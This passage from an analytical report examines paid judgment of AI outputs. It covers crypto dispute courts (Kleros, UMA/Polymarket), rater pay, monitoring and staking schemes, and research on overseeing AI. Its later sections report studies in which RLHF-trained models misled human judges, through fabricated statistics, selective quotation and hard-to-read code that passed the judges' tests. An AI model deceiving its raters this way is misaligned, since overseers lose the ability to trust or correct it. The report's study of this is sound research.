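Kleros calculated that this result would be extremely unlikely if people willing to take the bribe held half of the tokens. But many of the votes came from the same people. Of the ten jurors who cast at least two votes in these cases, eight voted the same way every time, so the 163 votes represent far fewer independent decisions.

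Kleros suggests that the jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, found the bribe too complicated, or distrusted the attacker's program. Several jurors said the bribes were too small. Like the students who refused to lie in Camera and colleagues' experiment, the jurors didn't always do what paid best. A company shouldn't count on this when the sums are larger or the raters care less about the project.

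### Growing agreement on a doubtful answer

The pilot's most useful evidence comes from eleven pictures that showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The only question in the court's instructions was whether a picture contained a doge, so the literal answer was yes. A separate rule barred such pictures from winning the cat prize, which may have confused people.

Challengers disputed all eleven pictures. Two got onto the list in early August, and jurors rejected the other nine. One picture survived its first challenge by votes of 2–1 and 4–3 and its second by 3–0, then lost a third by 2–1 and 5–2, although the picture had not changed. Over the 72 votes on these pictures, jurors became steadily less willing to vote "doge", and most of the later decisions against "doge" were unanimous.

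Kleros describes this as a kind of precedent, which made rulings easier to predict. Jurors agreed more as they moved away from a literal reading of their instructions, which shows why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. A company that saw its raters' agreement rise like this might easily conclude that they were getting better at the job.

Venice's rulers were also called doges, and a few people submitted portraits of them. Kleros points out that a juror who knows this might still vote "not doge" because the other jurors probably don't. The player who recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" faces the same problem. Jurors rejected one portrait 3–0. A portrait with an explanation written on the image won 3–0 and then 7–0 on appeal. Another, labelled as a man "believed to be" a doge, won its first vote 3–0 but lost the appeal 6–1.

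Written evidence can apparently make it safe for jurors to use specialist knowledge, since they can expect the other jurors to have read it too. A company could let a rater who notices a subtle error attach a short explanation before the others vote. But raters who see the explanation no longer judge independently, and a confident but mistaken one could mislead them all.

### The cat that nobody challenged

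By February 2019, one picture that clearly showed a cat had reached the list and qualified for the prize. Nobody challenged it during its 24-hour wait, so its submitter didn't have to bribe or fool any jurors.

People seem to have lost interest after the payments for good pictures ended on 31 October, even though cats then made up a much larger share of submissions. In theory, challengers should have searched harder because there were more bad entries to find. Kleros concluded that it needed to keep its community excited about the work. For a company with raters, it is probably simpler to assign the checks and pay for them.

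Another picture led to a dispute over the prize, which had risen from 2 ether and a digital collectible to 50 ether. According to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, the submitter got the picture listed unchallenged and then revealed that the animal, photographed from an unusual angle, was a cat. Kleros refused to pay because its rules required pictures to "clearly display a doge or a cat". Both sides agreed to let Kleros's jurors decide, and the jurors sided with Kleros.

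LexDAO thinks the ruling was wrong, since the rule seemed to exclude only animals that were hard to see. A reader's comment on the article defends Kleros's reading as arguable. The more serious objection is that the jurors owned Kleros's token and so had an interest in the success of the project that would have to pay. Goldin wanted voters to own tokens so that they would protect the list, but here ownership also gave them a reason to favour one side of the dispute. One juror who voted for the submitter wrote that the animal was "clearly a Doge", the opposite of what the submitter claimed.

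### Later Kleros cases and other registries

Kleros moved on to more serious work, such as certifying crypto tokens, which Bergolla, Seif and Eken (2022) describe in a case study of the court. By late 2022, 779 jurors had resolved 1,365 disputes, according to Abeer Sharma's *Kleros: Gaming in justice – Kleros response*. These figures show that people used the court, but not how many of its rulings were right.

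In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the critic deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts gained a majority in one of Kleros's specialised courts and used it to reject insurance claims in which they had a financial interest. The allegation is unproven. Drawing jurors at random would offer little protection against such an attack, because a holder with most of the deposited tokens would get most of the seats.

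Kleros's panels are only indirect evidence about Goldin's design, which lets any token holder vote. The best-known registries based on that design were adChain, Civil, which listed news organisations, and FOAM, which listed places on a map. Civil closed in June 2020, less than two years after its first token sale fell far short of its target. This suggests that few people wanted the token, but it isn't evidence that its holders judged newsrooms badly. Tabarrok's account of adChain's voters rejecting Facebook and the New York Times is more relevant to voters' accuracy, though it covers only two applicants. Judging the design fairly would require full vote counts from all three registries, like those Kleros published for its pilot.

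### How UMA settles disputed bets

The largest sums now depend on a system that isn't a registry but works much like one. Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events, from elections to ceasefires. When they disagree about what happened, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer. The process has four steps:

1. Somebody proposes a result and puts down a deposit, commonly around $750.
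2. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set time, usually two hours, it stands.
3. A first challenge usually resets the question, and somebody makes a new proposal.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the token holders. They vote by commit-reveal over about two days, and each token counts as one vote.

Critics at Oxford point out that UMA rewards voters for "honest participation" but defines the correct vote by majority consensus. Voters on the losing side can lose some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). UMA also weights votes by tokens and uses deposits and challenges.

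Few proposals reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) found that about 1 percent of proposals up to 30 November 2025 were disputed (1,604 of 159,447). Market Briefs reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

A low dispute rate is more reassuring here than it was for the dog pictures, because bettors who would lose money on a false result have a reason to challenge it. Usually no one has a similar financial reason to challenge a bad label.

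However, the voters may also have bets. A Wall Street Journal analysis in May 2026 linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, as Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Voters held open positions in more than 300 of the nearly 2,000 contracts disputed over the previous year. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain betting markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and that thirteen could reach the 65 percent needed to pass a result.

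A voter's bet on the result of a vote can outweigh the penalty for being in the minority. Suppose a voter holds $100,000 of tokens and would lose 1 percent, or $1,000, by voting with the losing side. If the voter also has $30,000 riding on the result, voting for the side they bet on pays off if it raises that side's chance of winning by more than about 3 percentage points. Large holders can change the odds that much, but small holders seldom can.

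### Disputed facts and disputed words

In 2025, Polymarket took $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. The market settled on "yes" although the two sides had not reached an agreement. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cited allegations that one token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes from three wallets. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that tracks crypto industry failures.

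Later that year, a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files also settled on "yes", although the government hadn't released any documents. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote* describes heavy buying at 99 cents or more on the dollar shortly before the end.

These two cases are the strongest evidence that UMA's process can get facts wrong, because outsiders could check whether there was a deal or a document. Many other disputes are about what a word means. In the best-known one, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some bettors called a suit and others didn't. Trading in the market exceeded $200 million, and UMA's voters resolved it as "no".

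UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. A voter who wanted to join the majority had a good reason to vote "no" again, whatever the later outfit looked like. The first ruling may have acted as a focal point, like the early rulings on pictures with both dogs and cats. Bettors accused large holders of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied.

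The disputes continued in 2026. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In another market, 87 percent of the UMA vote was for counting a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government as a deal between Israel and Hezbollah, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. A lawsuit now alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

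A lopsided vote doesn't settle such arguments. In June 2026, 98.6 percent of voting power supported "no" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Critics still accused large holders of exploiting ambiguous rules. Voters may have chosen "no" because the evidence was clear or because they expected "no" to win.

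Raters face the same problem with vague instructions. If a company tells them to flag "harmful" answers without defining the word, a reward for matching the majority pays them to guess how others will read it. Clearer instructions would help more than a larger bonus. Polymarket often clarifies its rules, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from the markets' creators. Most came before anyone had proposed a result, when a clarification can still guide the first answer.

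### Guessing or judging?

In *Guessing Is Not Judging* (June 2026), Oxford legal scholars Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argued that rulings by Kleros and UMA are not arbitral awards, the decisions of private arbitrators that courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce. They reasoned that jurors in these systems don't judge at all, because they are rewarded for predicting the majority.

They first argue that most disputes have no focal point. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually settle without paying for a ruling. Like Tabarrok, they add that voters may coordinate on a shared prejudice or mistake.

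They also argue that even a correct guess wouldn't be a judgment. Arbitrators look for the best-justified answer and give reasons for it, and panel members try to persuade one another. Kleros and UMA count votes without weighing reasons.

Sharma, writing for the Kleros team, had answered a similar critic, Jinzhe Tan, in 2022, arguing that jurors don't pick answers at random because they have evidence and written policies to guide them. Jurors can also publish their own analyses, debate cases in chat groups and appeal rulings they think are wrong. Sharma cited the pilot's bot calculation as evidence that lazy voting loses money on average, and complained that critics hadn't produced empirical evidence of unjust rulings.

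The reply is right that financial rewards don't automatically produce bad decisions, and that judges and arbitrators have biases too. But a calculation about glancing at dog pictures is little evidence of whether jurors will read a long contract. Discussion can help people find the best argument, but it also makes it easier to coordinate on an answer without examining the evidence. And critics would struggle to document many wrong rulings, because nobody has independently established the right ones.

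The legal status of a guess doesn't matter to a company that pays raters, since a guessed label would be useful if it were reliably correct. The first Oxford argument is more worrying, because the doubtful items that AI leaves to raters are the least likely to have an answer that everyone expects the others to choose.

### Comparing voters with AI models

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) compared UMA's token-voted rulings on 259 disputed Polymarket questions with the verdicts of five AI models. They told the models to use only information from before the ruling. The best model matched the ruling 89.6 percent of the time and the worst 71.4 percent.

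Wen and colleagues treat UMA's rulings as ground truth, so a model that correctly rejected a bad ruling would lose a point. The models could also search the web, where a later report might have revealed the result despite the instruction. The study shows that a voter could often predict the majority by asking a chatbot, but it can't show whether the majority or the chatbot was right.

Staff at Kleros found a similar difficulty with 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Ast, George and Dean report that ChatGPT 5.5 sided with the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors. The next version of Claude decided 11 of the 99 cases differently from Opus 4.7, ten of them in the company's favour. Without independent answers, the comparison can't show whether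 the newer model was more accurate or only stricter with customers.

An audit could provide those answers. Experts who don't know how the vote went could decide a random sample of cases, including some that nobody challenged, since disputes alone would miss errors like the cat. Tan also proposed giving the same cases to two juries, one paid for agreeing with the majority and one not, which Sharma called a good suggestion. A company could run the same comparison on its own raters, using items with known answers to see which group was right more often.

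## Observed practice in paid rating of AI outputs

Raters usually put down no deposit, but they can still lose income when someone disagrees with their judgment. A reviewer may reject a finished task, or a company may stop offering them work. These penalties differ from slashing mainly in who decides them and whether the rater learns the reason.

### Pay by the hour and pay by the task

Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms offered to US residents on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. Recruiters have offered lawyers as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*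 (2026).

Unpaid time can lower actual earnings. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes waiting for work and unpaid training among workers' complaints. Someone who does five hours of unpaid training for 20 hours of work at $45 an hour earns an average of $36 an hour over all 25 hours.

High hourly rates make agreement bonuses expensive. Suppose a legal memo takes 15 minutes to check, and a rater can guess the majority's verdict 80 percent of the time without reading it. The k/(1 − q) formula then requires a bonus of $30 for a rater whose time is worth $24 an hour and $500 for one whose time is worth $400 an hour.

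The unit of pay also determines which shortcut is tempting. If a task pays $10 and takes half an hour to do carefully, a rater who gets a chatbot to do it in ten minutes raises their pay from $20 to $60 an hour. A rater paid $20 an hour earns no more by finishing early, but can use the chatbot and take the remaining 20 minutes of paid time off. Companies that pay by the hour therefore have a reason to monitor raters' screens.

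### One rater's first two projects

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer it calls Katya. She had lost her content marketing work to AI when she answered an advertisement for copywriting starting at $45 an hour. The advertisement led to Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. An AI interviewed her, and she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software.

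Katya joined several hundred people writing ideal answers, detailed criteria for judging answers, and questions for a chatbot. Each task took hours and then went to another worker for review. Nobody told her which company's AI she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

Her next job offer was to grade chatbot conversations on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep.

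This is only one person's experience, but it shows a weakness in using future work as an incentive. If projects tend to last 20 hours instead of 200, a careless rater has a tenth as much to lose. Sudden cancellations also encourage people to work while exhausted, which makes them less accurate even if they try hard.

### How companies check the work

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, describes expert review as the industry's main method of quality control. It also lists questions with known answers and measures of agreement between raters among the established methods. Liu and colleagues are less flattering in their paper on golden questions, where they describe companies as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks.

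Other checks cover raters' behaviour instead of their answers. The consultancy Provectus built models for Appen, a large data-labelling company, that flag suspicious patterns in contributors' activity for fraud analysts to examine. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, uses identity checks and screen monitoring. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in four European countries in October 2026, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Scale AI says that it discloses the practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

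Screen monitoring can reveal a chatbot open in another window, but not one on the rater's phone. It also can't show whether the rater is reading an answer or only leaving it on the screen.

The main penalties and rewards compare with a registry's as follows:

| Practice | What the rater can lose | What the decision depends on | Closest registry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying only for approved tasks | Pay for finished work | A reviewer's opinion | Slashing, but without a vote |
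| Tying pay or access to an agreement score | A bonus or better-paid tasks | Other raters' answers | Majority reward |
| Golden questions | A bonus or further work | Known answers | None |
| Dropping a rater | All future earnings on the platform | Any of the above, or suspected cheating | Slashing of future pay |

When Sapien, a token-based labelling project, closed its original app, it told contributors with unpaid balances that their labels had to go through quality review and that it would pay only for approved ones. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a label, the rater had already done the work, and so lost as much as if they had forfeited a deposit equal to the payment.

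### Losing points for being right

An agreement score can punish correct answers without anyone intending it. How often this happens depends on who else is on the panel.

In the earlier panel of three careful raters, each rater is in the minority on about nine items in 100 and is right on only one of those nine. In such a panel, a low agreement score is a fairly good sign of bad work.

If a doctor who is right 95 percent of the time sat on a panel with two laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time, the doctor would be in the minority on 17 items in 100 and right on 15 of them. If the company issued a warning for every disagreement with the majority, nearly 90 percent of the doctor's warnings would be for correct answers. The company might not notice the problem, because the doctor's agreement score would still be higher than each layperson's, at 83 percent against 76.

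Workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report complain of unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. These complaints don't prove that companies mark raters down for correct minority answers. However, a rater who can't see how a score is calculated can't tell whether it fell because of a mistake or a disagreement, and would struggle to challenge it either way. Showing the rater the disputed item and the reviewer's reasons would help, as long as the company waits until everyone has voted.

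### How much work is careless?

Published figures on bad labels are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets, citing papers from 2023. That could mean a great deal of carelessness or none:

- If careful people would all choose the same answer, 20 percent wrong labels is what a company would get from raters who flipped a coin on 40 percent of items.
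- If 80 percent of people really prefer one answer and 20 percent the other, careful raters would produce the same figure without a single careless choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that raters gave the same answer 68 percent of the time when a question was repeated. That is the rate one would expect if each rater had a usual preference and chose it 80 percent of the time. Two such raters with the same preferences would also agree only 68 percent of the time, so their disagreements wouldn't show that their preferences differed.

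The same study discarded about 16 percent of its judgments, for failed attention checks and for other reasons. Careless judgments therefore probably made up less than 16 percent of the total, although attention checks miss people who read just enough to pass them.

Speed is even weaker evidence. Raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study took about two and a half minutes per sentence, including online research, but a quick answer might come from someone who skipped the research or already knew the subject. It is more useful to compare a rater's speed with their own earlier work, particularly if their accuracy on golden questions falls as they get faster.

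### Raters who use chatbots

As many as 40 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models in a text-summarising task, according to a 2023 study that Zhang and colleagues cite. That figure may not apply to rating today. Choosing between two answers takes much less typing than writing a summary, so a chatbot saves raters less time, but chatbots are now much better and far more people use them.

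More recently, several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The article describes internal documents from agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their staff for AI-assisted shortcuts. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, attributes the original report to the news site 404 Media.

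These dismissals show that the problem exists in professional work as well as on cheap crowdsourcing sites, but they don't show how common it is, because audits can miss people. Detection is hardest for the simplest ratings. Zhang and colleagues point out that most software for recognising AI writing needs text to analyse, which a multiple-choice label doesn't provide. A company could ask for written reasons, but it might then fire a useful judge who rated honestly and used a chatbot only to write the explanation.

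### Five causes of a bad label

Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels, and they don't assume that raters have bad intentions. Honest differences of opinion and unclear instructions can produce the same disagreement in the data. Putting more money at stake mainly helps when the cause is laziness.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
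|---|---|---|
| Laziness | Mistakes on easy golden questions, or accuracy that improves when checking pays more | Spot checks, pay for correct answers, and eventually no further work |
| Tiredness | Accuracy that falls during a session | Shorter sessions and work that doesn't arrive all at once |
| Honest disagreement | Raters who repeat their own choices but differ from one another | More raters per item, and data that preserve the split |
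| Unclear instructions | Disagreement concentrated on one kind of item, which shrinks after someone defines a term | Better instructions and a second round of labelling |
| Lack of expertise | Good work on general questions and persistent mistakes on specialist ones | Training, better sources or a different rater |

A company can test whether two raters disagree because they have different standards or because each is inconsistent by showing both the same 200 comparisons twice, several days apart. If each rater repeats 68 percent of their choices and the two agree with each other 68 percent of the time, there is no sign that their standards differ. If each repeats 95 percent of their choices but they agree only 68 percent of the time, they are consistently applying different standards.

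Those standards might be poor, since a rater who always chooses the longer answer is also perfectly consistent, so the test should include pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. If both raters pass, the company can ask them to explain a few of their disagreements. If they read an instruction differently, the company can clarify it. The company shouldn't try to remove disagreements that arise when raters want different things from a chatbot.

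Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who do the better-paid work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time employees working a second job. A second shift is likely to make people tired however well it pays. Requiring a deposit would not make them less tired, and they would risk losing money for mistakes caused by tiredness.

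### Sapien's first deposit scheme

Some projects have tried to solve these problems with tokens. Sapien, one of the most direct applications of registry ideas to AI data, required contributors to lock up its SAPIEN token before they could do complex tasks. Sapien's *PROOF OF QUALITY* sets out the earlier rules:

1. A higher-ranked contributor reviewed each finished task. Masters reviewed Experts, Experts reviewed Contributors, and Contributors reviewed Trainees. Critical tasks could have several reviewers.
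2. An occasional poor task led to a warning, retraining or temporary restrictions. Repeated problems or false reviews could cost up to 25 percent of the deposit, and fraud could cost all of it.
3. Contributors earned more if they ranked in the top fifth for performance, or if they locked up more tokens for longer.

The graduated penalties were more sensible than a registry's slashing, which takes tokens after every losing vote, because they gave careful people room for an occasional mistake. But Masters were the top rank, and nobody was named to check them. Gao and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy with trusted graders at the top, and the argument that people lower down will work honestly depends on those graders.

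The bonuses also rewarded wealth as much as skill. On a $10 task, a contributor of ordinary accuracy who locked up 2,500 tokens for a year earned $15. One who locked up 250 tokens for 30 days had to be in the top fifth for accuracy to earn about the same.

### Why Sapien wanted deposits

Sapien's chief executive defends staking on the basis of more than two years and 195 million tasks. Stone (2026), in *Proof of Quality*, writes that reputation scores failed because a bad actor could build up a good score over weeks and then exploit it by acting maliciously on a single valuable task. Stone adds that internal review failed because it added layers of reviewers without proving that any of them were right, and that paying per task encouraged speed. Staking is supposed to fix these problems by requiring a deposit, so that every bad judgment costs the rater money.

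The first argument holds for deliberate fraud. If a fraudulent task is worth $500, a $1,000 deposit can deter someone who plans to disappear afterwards and has no interest in future work. But a rater who coasts by skimming 500 tasks doesn't plan to disappear, and a deposit won't deter the skimming unless somebody notices it.

Sapien relies on agreement among validators. In its newer system, the customer writes a rubric, a set of criteria for good work, and validators score each item against it. According to Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality*, they vote by commit-reveal, the system weights their judgments by stake, and "aligned validators earn rewards, others are slashed." This design closely resembles version 1.1 of Goldin's registry.

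Sealed votes stop validators from copying one another's votes, but two validators can still ask the same chatbot. Sapien also accepts AI validators, and two copies of one model could agree on the same mistake without any dishonesty. Agreement between sealed votes may therefore not be the "genuine independent judgment" that Stone argues it is.

Stone notes that labellers consistently rate wordy answers as better, even when shorter ones are more accurate. This bias is also a problem for the scheme. If most of a panel shares it, the wordy answer wins and the scheme slashes the validator who noticed that the shorter one was more accurate.

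Scores can also drift towards one answer, much like the "high" and "low" labels in Frongillo and colleagues' model. Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes converting validators' responses into numbers from 0 to 100. Suppose items average 80, and a validator's impression of one item is 30. If half of the gap usually comes from the validator's own error, the best guess at another validator's impression is 55, so a validator paid for being close to the others would do better to report 55 than 30. If the others also halve their gaps, the best report rises to 67.5, and continued adjustment would bring it to 80 for every item. A rubric of specific, checkable points would slow this drift, because validators' impressions would differ less to begin with.

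Stone acknowledges that Sapien hadn't settled how much influence large deposits should have. The options included capping each validator's share, giving each additional token less weight, choosing validators by a lottery weighted by reputation, and choosing those who had deposited the most. The last option assumes that validators who deposit more are more confident in their own judgment, but they may only have more money or be confident about what the others will say.

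### Making deposits optional

In May 2026, Sapien, which had built its case on deposits, announced that it would no longer require them on every project. Customers could choose the level of assurance they needed, and the company would focus on skilled validation in areas such as security, robotics and medical imaging. The arrangement in which people earned money from basic weekly tasks would not return in its previous form. Sapien presented the change as a broader role for its token, not as an admission that deposits had failed.

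Sapien later let token holders earn returns without judging work themselves. They can deposit SAPIEN in a vault and earn up to 20 percent a year, and Sapien says they risk slashing only if they lock their tokens to back a validator. Outside backing could help a skilled validator who has no savings, and might avoid some of the legal limits on taking deposits from workers. But the backer would then lose money when the validator was careless, so the validator would have less reason to be careful unless backers could identify bad validators and stop backing them.

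### What is known about its accuracy

Before launch, Sapien wrote in a newsletter that the interesting engineering question was whether consensus "produces useful signals on messy, real datasets."

Sapien's first pilot on real product data is encouraging but small. Sapien reports that the system found all nine errors among 250 labels in automotive training data and that AI triage cut human review by 74 percent. But a system that catches only 72 percent of errors would still find all nine about one time in 20. The result also combines the work of AI and people, so it doesn't show how much the deposits contributed. Measuring that would require comparing similar validators who check the same labels with and without money at risk.

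The pilot also shows why deposits would have to provide much of the incentive to check labels. Only 3.6 percent of the labels were wrong, so a validator who approved everything would have been right 96.4 percent of the time. If the other validators were careful, a reward for voting with the majority would have to be about 28 times the cost of checking a label to make checking worthwhile.

These are the company's own figures. There still seems to be no independent evidence that its validators are accurate or that deposits make them more careful.

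A public challenge could provide a better test. Sapien has invited US robotics and AI teams to submit their hardest datasets. It will choose five teams and give a car or $25,000 to the first whose agreed targets it misses. Experts must supply reference judgments before the three-day period starts. Because Sapien picks the teams, the datasets may not be typical, but the experts' judgments would at least allow a check on validators that doesn't depend on their agreement with each other. Sapien has also proposed using ten experts' answers to test AI judges before those judges review 100 million items.

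## Studies of raters judging outputs they cannot check

A rater can approve a wrong answer because they never read it, or because they read it carefully and believed it. Better pay may prevent the first mistake, but it does much less to prevent the second, which is likely to become more common as AI models take on work their raters can't follow.

Suppose a rater gives yes-or-no verdicts, checks a share e of the items and guesses the rest. If the rater is right with probability a after checking and half the time when guessing, their overall accuracy is

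e × a + (1 − e) × 0.5.

A rater who checks 90 percent of items, is right 60 percent of the time after checking, and is right half the time otherwise has an overall accuracy of 59 percent. Checking every item would raise that to 60 percent, while a tool that makes checks 80 percent accurate would raise it to 77 percent. If the rater checks only 30 percent of items, overall accuracy starts at 53 percent, and would rise to 60 percent with full checking or 59 percent with the tool. A company that doesn't know how often its raters check can easily pay for the less effective change.

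Measuring a and e usually requires known answers. Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common basis for performance bonuses in studies of people making decisions with AI help. Researchers who paid those bonuses had the correct answers, but a company that pays people to rate difficult outputs often doesn't have them.

### Careful judges, wrong verdicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared AI outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training with a reward model. They paid people to judge the outputs in two tasks:

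- For reading comprehension, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw a long passage, a question, two possible answers and an AI's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to pick the right answer and earned $3 if they did and $1.50 if they didn't.
- For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether an AI's program worked. They could write their own tests and run them. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

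The researchers knew the correct answers for both tasks. Several people had read each passage without a time limit, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
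| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the outputs were hardly any more correct, but judges approved more of them. Laziness doesn't explain the increase, since judges used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up convincing statistics and quoted the passage selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the student judges wrote.

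In the first row of the table, the judges did worse than chance. At that error rate, a judge would earn an average of $2.12 per question, while someone flipping a coin would earn $2.25. Pay based on known answers therefore gave these judges no reason to keep reading.

The time limit probably caused some of the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and someone who reads 400 words a minute gets through 1,200 in three minutes. With half an hour, the same judges might have caught many of the mistakes.

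### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained models to answer questions about passages. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received any of the passages. A model trained this way can learn to give answers that sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

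Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer AI model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real judges seldom have time to check long sources.

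The dispute is mostly about whether ordinary training would produce such misleading outputs, and the critics have the better case there. But they didn't rerun the human study, in which raters who earned more for correct judgments used all their time and still approved most of the wrong answers on the reading task. That remains good evidence that careful judges can be misled, although the AI models were small and are now several generations old.

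### When most raters make the same mistake

Suppose a wrong answer fools 80 percent of raters, and the company pays a bonus for matching one other rater, picked at random. A rater who notices the mistake has a 20 percent chance of matching by rejecting the answer and an 80 percent chance by approving it. Rejecting it therefore costs this rater an average of 60 cents if the bonus is $1 and $6 if the bonus is $10, so raising the pay makes the error harder to correct. The raters who were fooled have no reason to look again, since they already collect the bonus 80 percent of the time.

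Hiring more raters to judge such answers makes the label less accurate, as with the larger appeal panels. The majority of five raters is wrong about 94 percent of the time. If the company also shows raters their scores, the few who see through these answers may learn to keep quiet, like the well-informed jurors in Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model.

A bonus for agreement favors approving a wrong answer once more than half of raters approve it, and a change in the AI can push raters past that point even if the payment rule stays the same. In the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues, judges approved 41 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65 percent afterwards. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a judge who rejected one would have matched a random colleague 59 percent of the time before RLHF and 35 percent afterwards. The bonus would therefore have favored rejecting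 wrong answers before RLHF and approving them afterwards.

Prelec's rule rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, so it can sometimes reward a minority who notice a mistake. Suppose 10 percent of raters reject a wrong answer. If the raters who were fooled expect 5 percent of others to reject it, and the rest expect 20 percent, the average prediction is below 10 percent and rejection scores well. But if the fooled raters expect 20 percent to reject it and the others think the mistake is obvious, the average prediction is above 10 percent and rejection scores badly.

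### Letting AI models argue

A second AI may be able to point out the first one's mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so they were still wrong more than four times out of ten after debate. The paper also reports a gain on related subtopics, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but its statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

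*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its study, 369 people on Prolific read a debate in which one side accused the real culprit in a story. They earned $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for choosing that side. Guessing would earn the bonus half the time, so perfect judgment paid only 25 cents more on average. To prevent skimming, the researchers also made participants keep each turn on screen for a minimum time and mark it as read before moving on, and they excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. A company could use similar controls, but they would have the same limits as screen monitoring.

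Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in their fact-checking study. Raters saw two AI fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Their accuracy was 64.9 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so raters may have ignored it, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides. From their review of earlier research, Jain and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as when only they have read the passage.

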